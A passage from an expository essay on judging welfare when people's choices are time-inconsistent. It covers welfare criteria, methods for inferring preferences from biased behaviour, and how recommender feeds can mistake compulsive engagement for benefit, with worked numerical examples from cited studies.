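All three selves prefer never smoking to smoking on both days, so he would be better off never smoking under both the Pareto criterion and the long-run criterion. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the two criteria often lead to the same conclusions. But they differ when the choice is between one cigarette and none. Today's self would like to smoke now and never again, but that would make tomorrow's self worse off, so the Pareto criterion can't rank that plan against never smoking.

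The assumption that selves don't care about the past has odd results. Bernheim and Rangel note that it makes saving everything until the last day of one's life Pareto optimal, even for someone with no present bias, because any other plan would leave the last self with less. It also means that the 65-year-old saver clearly benefits from his own thrift, since he has the money and his regret about missed holidays does not count.

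### Never overruling a choice

Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule based only on choices. One option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the benefit of exercise were 9 units instead of 8, the office worker would choose it over the nap on both Monday and Tuesday, so by this rule exercise would be better for her. With a benefit of 8, she chooses exercise on Monday and the nap on Tuesday, so neither is better.

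They prove that the rule never produces a cycle, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. They also prove that any criterion that ranks more options sometimes overrules a choice.

The drawback is that the rule leaves many options unranked. The sophisticated moviegoer used his only coupon on the mediocre film when he could have waited for the best one, so the rule does not rank the best film higher. The smoker smokes each day when he could abstain, so the rule also does not rank never smoking above smoking on both days, even though all his selves prefer never smoking.

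Bernheim and Rangel show that for beta-delta preferences, the rule is very demanding when it covers every way of reaching a decision, including in stages. Plan A is better than plan B only if A has the higher total when its future satisfactions get the weights βδ, (βδ)², (βδ)³ and so on, while those of B get the usual beta-delta weights. If β is 0.95, δ is 1 and a period is a day, a benefit from plan A that arrives in 30 days gets a weight of only 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, and one that arrives in a year gets almost none. They concede that the rule may then help with short delays but not with saving for retirement.

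Bernheim and Rangel suggest two ways to reach more conclusions about a person's welfare. One is to ignore choices she makes while misunderstanding her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of a car, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addiction has a similar effect. In their account, repeated drug use causes cues associated with the drug to disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards. They would therefore judge an addict's welfare by the choices he makes away from those cues. This relies on evidence from neuroscience, and critics can dispute how far it applies to an ordinary craving.

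The other way is to count only decisions that settle a whole plan at once. When people spread their spending over a lifetime, the best plan is then the one they prefer at the first date. Later selves cannot change what was consumed in the first period, so only the first self can choose between plans that differ in that period. If the period is short, the result is close to the long-run criterion. But the fact that later selves cannot make this choice is no evidence that the first self judges better.

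### A rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

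In one experiment, students set a median value of $7.12 on a coffee mug when they were selling it, but only $3.12 when they were choosing between a mug and money. The two values seem inconsistent, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They then imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may not determine which option is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. Removing all of Joe's mistakes would then reveal no hidden preference between cake and fruit.

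The same doubt applies to present bias. Complete self-control would let SuperReasoner do whatever he judged best, but it would not determine how much today's pleasure should count against next year's health. If giving extra weight to today is not an error of reasoning, correcting all such errors would not remove it.

The critique is weaker against the smoker's wish to quit, because he states that wish himself and nobody has to reconstruct it. Infante and colleagues accept that a two-system model may be a reasonable way to represent drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, but they are more sceptical about extending such models to everyday inconsistencies.

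Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification can do without an inner agent if it relies on structural rather than procedural rationality. Roughly, structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and procedural rationality concerns how she reaches them. This avoids the implausible psychology of an inner agent, but it may not settle a conflict between preferences. The smoker's attitudes would fit together whether he stopped wanting to smoke or stopped wanting to quit.

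Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, proposed in 2004 to judge economic arrangements without asking what people really prefer. Under his opportunity criterion, it is good for people to have more options, whatever they turn out to want. A person who plans one thing and does another is responsible for both, and neither counts as a mistake. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's later book as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, where the aim is to find arrangements that people could agree to.

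The criterion works poorly for people who want fewer options. The women who asked for the mask to be out of reach wanted to lose an opportunity, which the criterion does not count as a gain. One could count their chance to bind themselves as another opportunity, but then adding one opportunity takes away another, and the rule that more is better no longer gives an answer.

### Desires about desires

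Harry Frankfurt proposed a different test in 1971. People have desires about their own desires, and the smoker may want a cigarette while also wanting that craving not to move him. If he smokes anyway, in Frankfurt's view he lacks freedom of will. Another smoker may crave cigarettes just as strongly and be content to give in. Both could smoke the same amount, so an economist couldn't tell them apart by their consumption.

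Frankfurt's account does not depend on comparing preferences held at different times. His smoker is in conflict even as he lights up, whereas the beta-delta smoker has only one ranking at that moment. Frankfurt's version seems closer to how many smokers describe themselves.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If the smoker's craving can fail to represent him, so can his wish to be rid of it, and a third desire supporting that wish would raise the same question. Frankfurt replied that no further desire is needed once a person identifies with one of his desires wholeheartedly. But a person may be wholehearted about different things at different times. The woman in labour may want relief and no longer wish to resist that desire. Frankfurt's test would then count both her earlier request and her later one as her own, each at the time she made it.

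### Whether later selves are like other people

The Pareto criterion treats a person's successive selves as separate individuals for convenience. Parfit thought there was some truth in the comparison. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that this connection comes in degrees. A man of 70 may be only weakly connected to the boy he was at 15.

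Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may make him suffer fifty years later. The boy cares about his future self much as he might care about a stranger. Parfit suggests that this may not be irrational, because the connection between the two really is weak. But he concludes that it may be morally wrong, since we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

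This gives a person some reason to discount the distant future, but it does not justify present bias. The office worker has almost the same memories and character on Wednesday as on Tuesday. Weak connection could explain a weight that falls slowly over decades, but it could hardly explain one that drops to 0.7 overnight and then stays there.

Parfit also describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe that she owes her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it.

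The obstetrician can't reason like this, because the woman who begs for anaesthesia is closely connected to the woman who refused it, and will still be tomorrow. If they are the same person in every way that matters, it is harder to see why she can't withdraw her earlier refusal, as patients ordinarily can.

### The three cases compared

The table shows what each view implies for the smoker, the woman in labour and the saver.

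| | Smoker | Woman in labour | Saver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | Better off quitting | Depends on how bad the pain is | Depends on what he wanted in advance |
| Pareto criterion | Better off never smoking than always smoking | No ranking | Saving was fine, unless his regret counts |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | No ranking, or quitting if one ignores choices made near cues | No ranking, unless pain kept her from understanding her options | Saving was fine if he always chose it |
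| Sugden's opportunity criterion | He should be free to smoke or quit | Anaesthesia should be available | He had the opportunity to spend |
| Rizzo and Whitman | The self that wants to quit has no special authority | Nor does the self that refused | Nor does the self that saved |
| Frankfurt's test | Quitting, if he wants the craving not to move him | Depends on whether she still wants to resist | Spending, if he wished he could let himself |
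| Parfit's comparison | Smoking may wrong his later self | She is still the same person | He may have given his later self too much |

The smoker's case produces the most agreement. Most of the views favour quitting, at least if he keeps trying to quit and regards his craving as an intrusion. Sugden, Rizzo and Whitman do not object to his quitting, but they deny that his inconsistency gives an outsider the authority to make him quit. A contract he chooses himself is therefore easier to defend than a tax or a ban, although even the contract has a drawback under the opportunity criterion.

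For the woman in labour, the views conflict or give no answer, but the obstetrician has to do something. Asking her the next day may not settle who was right because, as Parfit's hospital patient shows, people care much less about pain once it is over. She might be grateful to have gone without anaesthesia even if the experience was not worth the pain.

The saver's case depends on what he wanted before each choice. Suppose that every year he planned to travel the next year, then put it off. A trip was worth 6 units to him at the time, and keeping the money was worth 5 units later. But when he had to decide, he gave the future extra weight, with a β of 1.3, so the money counted for 6.5 and he kept it. Setting β to 1 reverses the decision, so by the long-run criterion he should have gone. The criterion therefore doesn't always favour patience.

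If he had no plans to travel until he changed his mind at 65, he has no reason for regret under the long-run criterion, which judges each decision by what he preferred at an earlier date. His regret can't count under Bernheim and Rangel's rule either, since nobody can choose a different past. Yet he may regret his thrift for twenty years, and if a preference has authority because it lasts, his wish that he had saved less has some authority too.

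Preferences about distant choices can also be distorted. Kivetz and Keinan's results suggest that a 65-year-old who chose not to spend when he was younger still feels what he missed, but has largely forgotten how guilty spending would have made him feel. In 2008 they reported that people who imagined how they would feel about a choice in the distant future became more inclined to indulge themselves. The preference a person holds from a distance is therefore not always the patient one.

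## Inferring preferences from inconsistent behaviour

Applying any of these criteria requires knowing what the person prefers. An economist can ask people or run an experiment, but a program that suggests films or plans trips often has only a record of past choices.

Computer scientists use the term inverse reinforcement learning for inferring preferences from such a record. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer assigns a reward to each outcome, and a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the program observes someone's behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. Like economists who rely on revealed preference, they assumed that people choose what is best for them.

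### The assumption of random error

Nobody always picks the best option, so most later methods assume that people choose well apart from random error. In the most common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × value). The person chooses at random if α is zero and almost always takes the best option if α is very large. With two options whose values differ by g, she chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αg)).

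Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that a model like this can predict a smoker's behaviour well and still be wrong about what he values. With the earlier numbers (6 units of pleasure now, 8 units of health lost tomorrow and β = 0.7), smoking seems 0.4 units better to him when he has a cigarette at hand. If his α is 5, he smokes 88 percent of the time. The table compares two observers who know his α.

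| | Allows only for random error | Also allows for present bias |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred value of a cigarette | +0.4 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Predicted chance that he smokes when he has one at hand | 88% | 88% |
| Predicted chance that he chooses today to smoke tomorrow | 88% | 0.1% |

If the observers see him only when he has cigarettes, their predictions are equally good, and more observations only make the first observer surer of the wrong answer. Present bias pushes every choice in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out over many choices as random errors do.

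### A walk past the donut shop

Evans and colleagues built a model that infers people's preferences and biases together. They tested it on walkers looking for somewhere to eat on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical donut shops. The shortest route to the café passes the donut shop that is further from the start. Each meal has an immediate value on arrival and a delayed value one step later, so a donut can be tempting even if it is worse overall.

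A walker called Alice sets off on the shortest route to the café but turns into a donut shop on the way. This is odd whatever her preferences, because even if she had wanted a donut from the start, she could have gone to a nearer donut shop. Another walker, Beth, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop Alice entered.

The model explains both paths with hyperbolic discounting. The value of taking action a in situation s, when the action is d steps away, is

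EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The first term is the discounted satisfaction from the action itself. The second is the expected value of everything that follows, starting with the next situation s′ and action a′. A naive walker assumes she will choose a′ according to her present discounting, with a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated walker knows the delay will be zero when she gets there, and predicts a′ accordingly. Both choose their current action with d set to zero.

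Suppose, for example, that k is 1, and that a donut gives 10 units on arrival and −6 a step later, while the café gives nothing on arrival and 14 a step later. The nearer donut shop is 3 steps from the start and the further one is 4. The café is 6 steps away by the short route and 8 by the long one. The turning for the further donut shop comes after 3 steps.

| | Value from the start | Value from the turning |
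|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 | |
| Further donut shop | 10/5 − 6/6 = 1 | 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 |
| Café by the short route | 14/8 = 1.75 | 14/5 = 2.8 |
| Café by the long route | 14/10 = 1.4 | |

Alice is naive, so she takes the short route towards the café, which is worth 1.75 to her at the start. She gives in at the turning, where the donut is worth 3 to her and the café 2.8. Beth is sophisticated. She knows that she would end up at the further donut shop if she took the short route, and that shop is worth only 1 to her at the start. She therefore takes the long route to the café, which is worth 1.4. If there were no long route, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

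### Inferring tastes and bias together

An observer sees only the walker's path and has to infer what produced it. Evans and colleagues describe the walker by five things: her beliefs about which shops are open, the value of each meal to her, how steeply she discounts, how often she makes random errors, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of bias. Their program calculates how likely the observed path would be under each of many combinations of these. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying this likelihood by the combination's prior probability to find how plausible the combination is given the path.

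With the numbers above, a naive walker who makes no errors would take Alice's path only if the café's delayed value is between 10.4 and 15. Below 10.4, she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and above 15 she would have walked past the further one. The program similarly infers that, if Alice is naive, she values the café more than the donut shop, but not too much more.

Temptation is only one possible explanation for these paths. Alice may not have known that the nearer donut shop was open, or may like the further one better. Beth may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it had closed. When Evans and colleagues allowed for these possibilities, the program rated them above temptation, because temptation explains the paths only if the values fall within a narrow range. They also asked 71 people to explain one path or the other in their own words, and the three best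 explanations of each path were the same for the program and the people. In a separate experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker liked the café and was well informed. They rated temptation as the best explanation for Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's.

In one test, a walker went to a donut shop twice and once took Beth's long route to the café. A model with only random error infers that she prefers donuts, but Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café.

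A simplified calculation shows how one café visit can outweigh two donut visits. Suppose a café-lover who struggles with temptation has a 40 percent chance of making each donut visit and a 20 percent chance of taking the long route to the café. A donut-lover who makes random errors has an 80 percent chance of making each donut visit but only a 4 percent chance of taking the long route. The three visits have a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.032 for the café-lover and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.026 for the donut-lover. If the two types were equally likely beforehand, the walker is now 56 percent likely to be a café-lover. If the donut-lover would take the long route by mistake only 1 percent of the time, the figure rises to 83 percent. Evans and colleagues' figure of 0.59 also increased as they lowered the prior probability of large random errors.

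Of 50 people asked the same question, 54 percent said that the walker preferred the café. This share can't be compared directly with the model's 0.59, which is the probability that the café is her favourite. If everyone had agreed with the model, they should all have answered "the café". The sample is also too small for 54 percent to show that most people would give this answer, but the result does show that many people don't simply take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one.

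Agreement with human judges is a limited test because the judges may be wrong too. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work. Their model also assumes that a walker's real preferences are those she would have without discounting. This assumption goes further than the long-run criterion, which keeps ordinary impatience.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

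Evans and colleagues' program could separate preferences from bias because they told it which biases to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without such help. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. They assume the observer knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation.

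Even this observer can't tell what the smoker values, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from those rewards. The table shows how this argument applies to her.

| What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Health more than cigarettes | He gives too much weight to the present |
| Doing exactly what he does in each situation | He always takes the best action |
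| Nothing | He follows fixed rules that have no aim |
| The opposite of the first row | He makes the first row's choices by getting everything backwards |

All four accounts imply the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation can rule any of them out. An assistant that acted on the wrong one could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that, if any reward function is possible, every policy open to the assistant risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

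When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account of the person. Any complete account determines her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The second and third accounts in the table need little more than this description, so they are about as simple as any account can be. The second adds a rule that gives a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. The fourth reverses the sign of both the values and the planner in the first, so it is only slightly longer than the first.

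Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a reasonable account, one that matches human judgements of what is rational, is much more complex than the simplest ones. A reasonable account would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. But the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by combining her real values with her real biases. In that case the real account would be slightly shorter than the others, and a strict preference for simplicity would favour it. Such a slight difference is a fragile basis for a conclusion, because the choice of programming language can also change the lengths.

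People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that these beliefs don't come from observation alone. The follow-up essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting what they will do. A program that predicts behaviour well may therefore still have inferred the wrong preferences.

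### Removing a known bias

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that an observer may be unable to tell what would be best for a person without the bias, even if she has the right assumptions, knows exactly how the person discounts and has unlimited data.

In the example, someone can buy a gym membership at a loss of 1 unit, then exercise at a loss of 16, and later gain a benefit of 30. She multiplies each effect by 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of steps until it occurs. The second column below shows different values that lead to the same behaviour.

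| | Wants the benefits of exercise | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | +30 | 0 |
| Best plan that starts with buying, valued beforehand | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 |
| Exercising, valued once at the gym | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 |
| Best plan without discounting | Join and exercise (+13) | Join and go home (+1) |

If she is naive, she joins the gym and then goes home in both cases. The two sets of values also give her the same chance of making a random error at each step, so her mistakes don't help the observer tell the cases apart either. But an assistant designed to correct for her discounting should urge her to exercise in the first case and leave her alone in the second.

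Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In almost any environment with a limited number of steps, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting. This holds unless the exponential rate gives the next step the same weight as the person's own discounting. The theorem therefore matters most to an assistant that tries to remove a bias. An assistant that kept the person's own discounting would avoid this problem, but it would help her to skip the gym.

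The theorem does not show how plausible the counterpart is. Few people like owning a gym membership for its own sake, and an observer who knows this can favour the first column. She could also watch the person in other situations, such as when a friend offers a free visit. Someone with the first set of values might accept a visit planned for a later date, but someone with the second set would always refuse.

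### When a bias is informative

If an observer knows the bias and has a short list of possible preferences, the bias can even make the preferences easier to infer. On Beth's walk, someone who didn't discount would take the short route to the café whenever the café's value was above 4, the total value of a donut, so an observer would learn little more than that she preferred the café. Beth takes the long route only if the café's value is between 13 and 15. Below 13 she would settle for the nearer donut shop, and above 15 she could trust herself on the short route.

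Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They gave simulated people planning biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism or hyperbolic discounting. An observer who knew the bias then tried to infer the rewards from their behaviour. In small random environments with 64 possible sets of rewards, every type of bias except one had some strength at which the observer learned more than from perfectly rational people. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

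In a driving simulation, a short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed would leave the road to overtake, while one who cared less would merge between two cars. A driver who planned further ahead merged whatever her preferences. An observer inferring the driver's preferences from four possible sets typically gave the right one a probability of about 50 percent when she planned three steps ahead, but only 25 percent, no better than a guess, when she planned seven steps ahead.

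The advantage disappears if the observer gets the bias wrong. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as prone to random errors could be worse than ignoring her behaviour altogether. If a short-sighted walker goes for a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off, this observer will conclude that she values the two about equally. In many cases, though, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do much better than assuming random error.

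These results are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate, who allow any reward function, whereas Chan and colleagues consider between 4 and 64. The results are also limited to simulated people, whose rewards the researchers chose. Chan and colleagues say they couldn't run the same test on real people because nobody knows what those people's true rewards are. Asking people wouldn't solve this, since the same biases might affect their answers.

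### People who are still learning

Some people change their choices because they are discovering what they like. Someone new to films may try several genres before settling on thrillers. A program that assumes she chose well from the start will misread her early choices.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study two kinds of learner. The first only has to do almost as well, on average in the long run, as if she had always chosen the best option. An observer can find out what this learner likes best by predicting that it is whatever she chose last, but can't learn how much she likes anything else. If she watches only thrillers, she may dislike every other genre or enjoy them all just as much as thrillers, because her choices would be optimal in either case.

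The second kind of learner makes the usual random errors, so she chooses better options more often, and her estimate of how much she likes each option gradually becomes accurate. An observer can then work out how strongly she prefers one option to another from how often she chooses each. If α is 1 and she eventually watches thrillers twice as often as comedies, thrillers are worth ln 2 (about 0.7) units more to her than comedies.

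Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't model time inconsistency, and it would complicate their method. If someone's choices drift from her original plans, a program that assumes she is learning will infer her preferences from the later choices, whereas one that assumes present bias will infer them from the plans. The smoker's choices settle on smoking, so the first program would conclude that he has discovered how much he likes it.

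### Plans, regrets and commitments

Plans, expressions of regret and signed contracts could help to separate these explanations, but they are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too. Each is useful only with a further assumption.

Plans can separate the two accounts of the smoker. If he were asked about tomorrow, he would almost never choose to smoke if he had present bias, but usually would if he didn't. Plans can also show whether a new gym member wants to exercise. To use a plan this way, a program has to assume that the person meant it and learned nothing important afterwards. Treating the plan as what the person really wants also means choosing a welfare criterion.

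Regret could show that a repeated choice is not what a person wants, as when someone smokes every day and wishes each evening that he hadn't. The program would have to assume that his judgement in the evening is more reliable than his judgement when he lit the cigarette. It would also have to distinguish regret over a lapse of self-control from regret over a choice made in ignorance, since someone who is still learning what she likes may regret a dull film that she had good reason to try. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on people's judgements of themselves, citing evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their values and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A program would still have to select which of these judgements to use.

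A commitment is harder to dismiss as mere talk if it involves some sacrifice, as Beth's extra steps do. The program's inference still relies on the assumption that the person understood the restriction and wanted it only to control her later choices. Refusing a commitment doesn't show that she is content with her choices, and even clearly wanting one doesn't show that she would otherwise give in.

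Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision as well as at what she decides. In their example, a poker player with a strong hand stays in the game, which could fit either of two opposite goals. If she stays because she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, she wants the money. If she stays because her opponent's confidence makes her expect to lose, she may want to flatter him by letting him win. To use her reasoning as evidence, an observer would have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards, the opponent and the chance of winning.

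## Feeds and assistants that learn from what users do

Companies that run social media feeds infer what users want mostly from what those users did before. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the usual method. A program scores each post or video in a pool by predicting how a user will react to it, then puts those with the highest scores at the top. It mainly predicts engagement, such as clicks, shares and watch time. Because people may engage with things of little value to them, many companies use other signals as well.

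### How a longer session can be a worse one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the company to a host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and may refill it, although the guest who emptied it was hoping he would take it away.

In the model, a user views items one after another. While her reflective side is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and the time the item takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, her reflective side stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of hooking her impulsive side, and if it does, she goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

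She therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she views another p/(1 − p) items on average before she stops, and loses W on each. Together these give

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Her reflective side foresees all this, so she doesn't open the app if the utility would be negative. In the table, W is 1 and v is 1.5.

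| Content | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| q = 0.9, p = 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0, since a visit would be worth −4 | 0 |
| q = 13/14, p = 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Suppose the company changes its videos and sessions lengthen from 10 videos to 14. The new videos may be harder to stop watching (p = 0.8), which cuts her utility from 5 to 1. Or they may hold her interest for longer (q = 13/14), which raises it to 7. The company can't tell from session length alone which has happened. If it keeps making the videos harder to stop watching, sessions grow until p reaches 5/6, and then she suddenly quits the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce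 they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

The length of a session can be a misleading measure of how much the user benefits, even when she has no trouble stopping. A drawn-out series of instructional videos might give her 20 items worth 1.2 each, for a utility of 20 × 0.2 = 4, when a better series would have given her 10 items worth 1.5 each, for a utility of 10 × 0.5 = 5.

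Moreish content can sometimes leave her better off. Suppose content that hooks people also tends to be more enjoyable, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. At p = 0.5, each item she wants is worth 1.7 and her utility is 7 − 1 = 6, more than the 5 she gets at p = 0. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.9, where they last between 18 and 19 items and her utility is zero.

The model treats only the reflective side's preferences as the user's own, which Rizzo and Whitman would dispute. It also assumes that she correctly predicts what a visit will be worth and doesn't form habits.

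### Other signs a company could look for

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out how moreish content is, such as asking people how long they wanted to stay. In the table, the user with p = 0.8 wanted 10 items and viewed 14. A company could work out her p from the 4 extra items, since p/(1 − p) = 4 when p = 0.8. The user with better content also viewed 14 items, but wanted all of them. A company shouldn't simply minimise unwanted viewing, though, since that figure is also zero for people who have quit, and the user who enjoys moreish content is best off when she views one item more than she wanted.

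The number of users is also informative, because the value of a person's time, W, varies. With v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, a person visits only if her W is at most 15 divided by the session length. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens sessions from 11 items to 14 among the people who stay, but it also lowers this limit from 1.36 to 1.07, so everyone with a W between those values leaves. A company that measured only the remaining users' sessions would think it had improved the feed.

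Reminders to take a break can be both a test and a remedy. If many people leave when one appears, the content was probably hard to stop watching. Suppose a reminder takes as long as an item, has no value in itself and doesn't satisfy the user's interest. When p is 0.8, replacing a tenth of the items with reminders raises her utility from 1 to 1.3, but replacing a fifth lowers it to 0.7, because the reminders take time too. When p is 0, replacing even a tenth lowers her utility from 5 to 3.9. Autoplay should raise p, since it gives her fewer occasions to reconsider.

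### Paying people to put down their phones

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured how much time people spend on their phones beyond what they would choose in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants, chosen at random, could set a daily time limit for each app. Independently of this, some received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

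| | Reduction in daily use compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Limits available, over 12 weeks | 22 minutes (16%) |
| Payments, while they lasted | 56 minutes (39%) |
| Payments, in the three weeks after they ended | 19 minutes |
| Payments, in the three weeks after that | 12 minutes |

Participants usually couldn't override a limit once they reached it, and changes took effect only the next day. Limits were optional, but 78 percent of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Few commitment devices have been so popular. Confusion is also less likely to explain this demand than demand for a contract people accept once, because participants set and kept their limits over many weeks.

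The payments had a lasting effect, which suggests that using social media is partly a habit. Participants predicted this effect accurately, and they learned about the payments three weeks in advance. Becker and Murphy's rational addict would have started cutting down early, to weaken the habit before it became expensive. Participants cut down early by only 12 percent as much as Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits, so they seem to have known about the habit but barely acted on that knowledge.

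Participants also understood their own self-control problems fairly well. The control group underestimated its use over the following three weeks by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. Augenblick and Rabin found much more naivety in their experiment on tedious work, perhaps because people have had more practice with their phones.

Self-control problems would account for 22 minutes of use a day if limits removed them entirely and if using social media today didn't lead to more use tomorrow. When they include habit, Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would eventually use the apps 48 minutes (31 percent) less a day. This estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to incentives. The participants were also volunteers, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys had guided people through setting limits that matched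 their ideal use, so an app that merely offered limits would probably have had less effect.

The effect varied widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy paper on the same experiment, report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They estimate that these problems cost American users about $20 billion a year in total. They also cite estimates that individual platforms provide benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year. People can overuse something and still benefit from it, like the user with p = 0.5, who views one item too many but still has a net gain of 4 units.

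Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require platforms and phone makers to build in time limits and regularly prompt people to consider them, or to set default limits that users can change or remove. They also discuss regulating design features that worsen self-control problems, but find it hard to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones, which is the same problem as with the two 14-item sessions. They want researchers to have access to platforms' data partly for this reason.

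### Whether people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose judging content by whether people return after seeing it. They assume that a useful session keeps bringing someone back for a long time, while the pull of a moreish one soon fades. In their model, the rate at which a person visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)]

Here μ is her basic rate of visiting, the sum runs over her earlier sessions, and s is the time since each one. On average, a session triggers a₁ further visits through its moreishness and a₂ through its usefulness. The effect of moreishness fades at rate b₁, which is faster than the rate b₂ at which the effect of usefulness fades.

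The table compares a purely moreish session with a purely useful one. Each triggers one further visit on average, but the moreish session's effect fades at a rate of 2 per day and the useful session's at 0.1 per day.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, moreish session | Extra visits per day, useful session |
|---|---|---|
| Just after | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 day | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 2 days | 0.04 | 0.08 |
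| 1 week | practically 0 | 0.05 |

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a program can separate the two effects using only a record of when people visited and what they saw. In simulations, recommending what the program estimated to be useful gave users much more value than maximising engagement did.

However, the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, and real people may not. In the phone experiment, three weeks of lower use led to lower use several weeks later, so people may keep returning out of habit as well as satisfaction. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out long-term addiction. A company that used their method on habitual users might mistake habit for lasting value.

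### Letting users say what they want

Companies can also ask people directly what they want to see. In 2023 Smitha Milli and her colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for people with the latest posts from accounts those people followed. The algorithm showed more angry posts that were hostile to the other political side, and people did not prefer the political posts it chose. When the researchers reordered posts by what people said they wanted to see, less anger and hostility appeared near the top, but people also risked seeing less from the other side.

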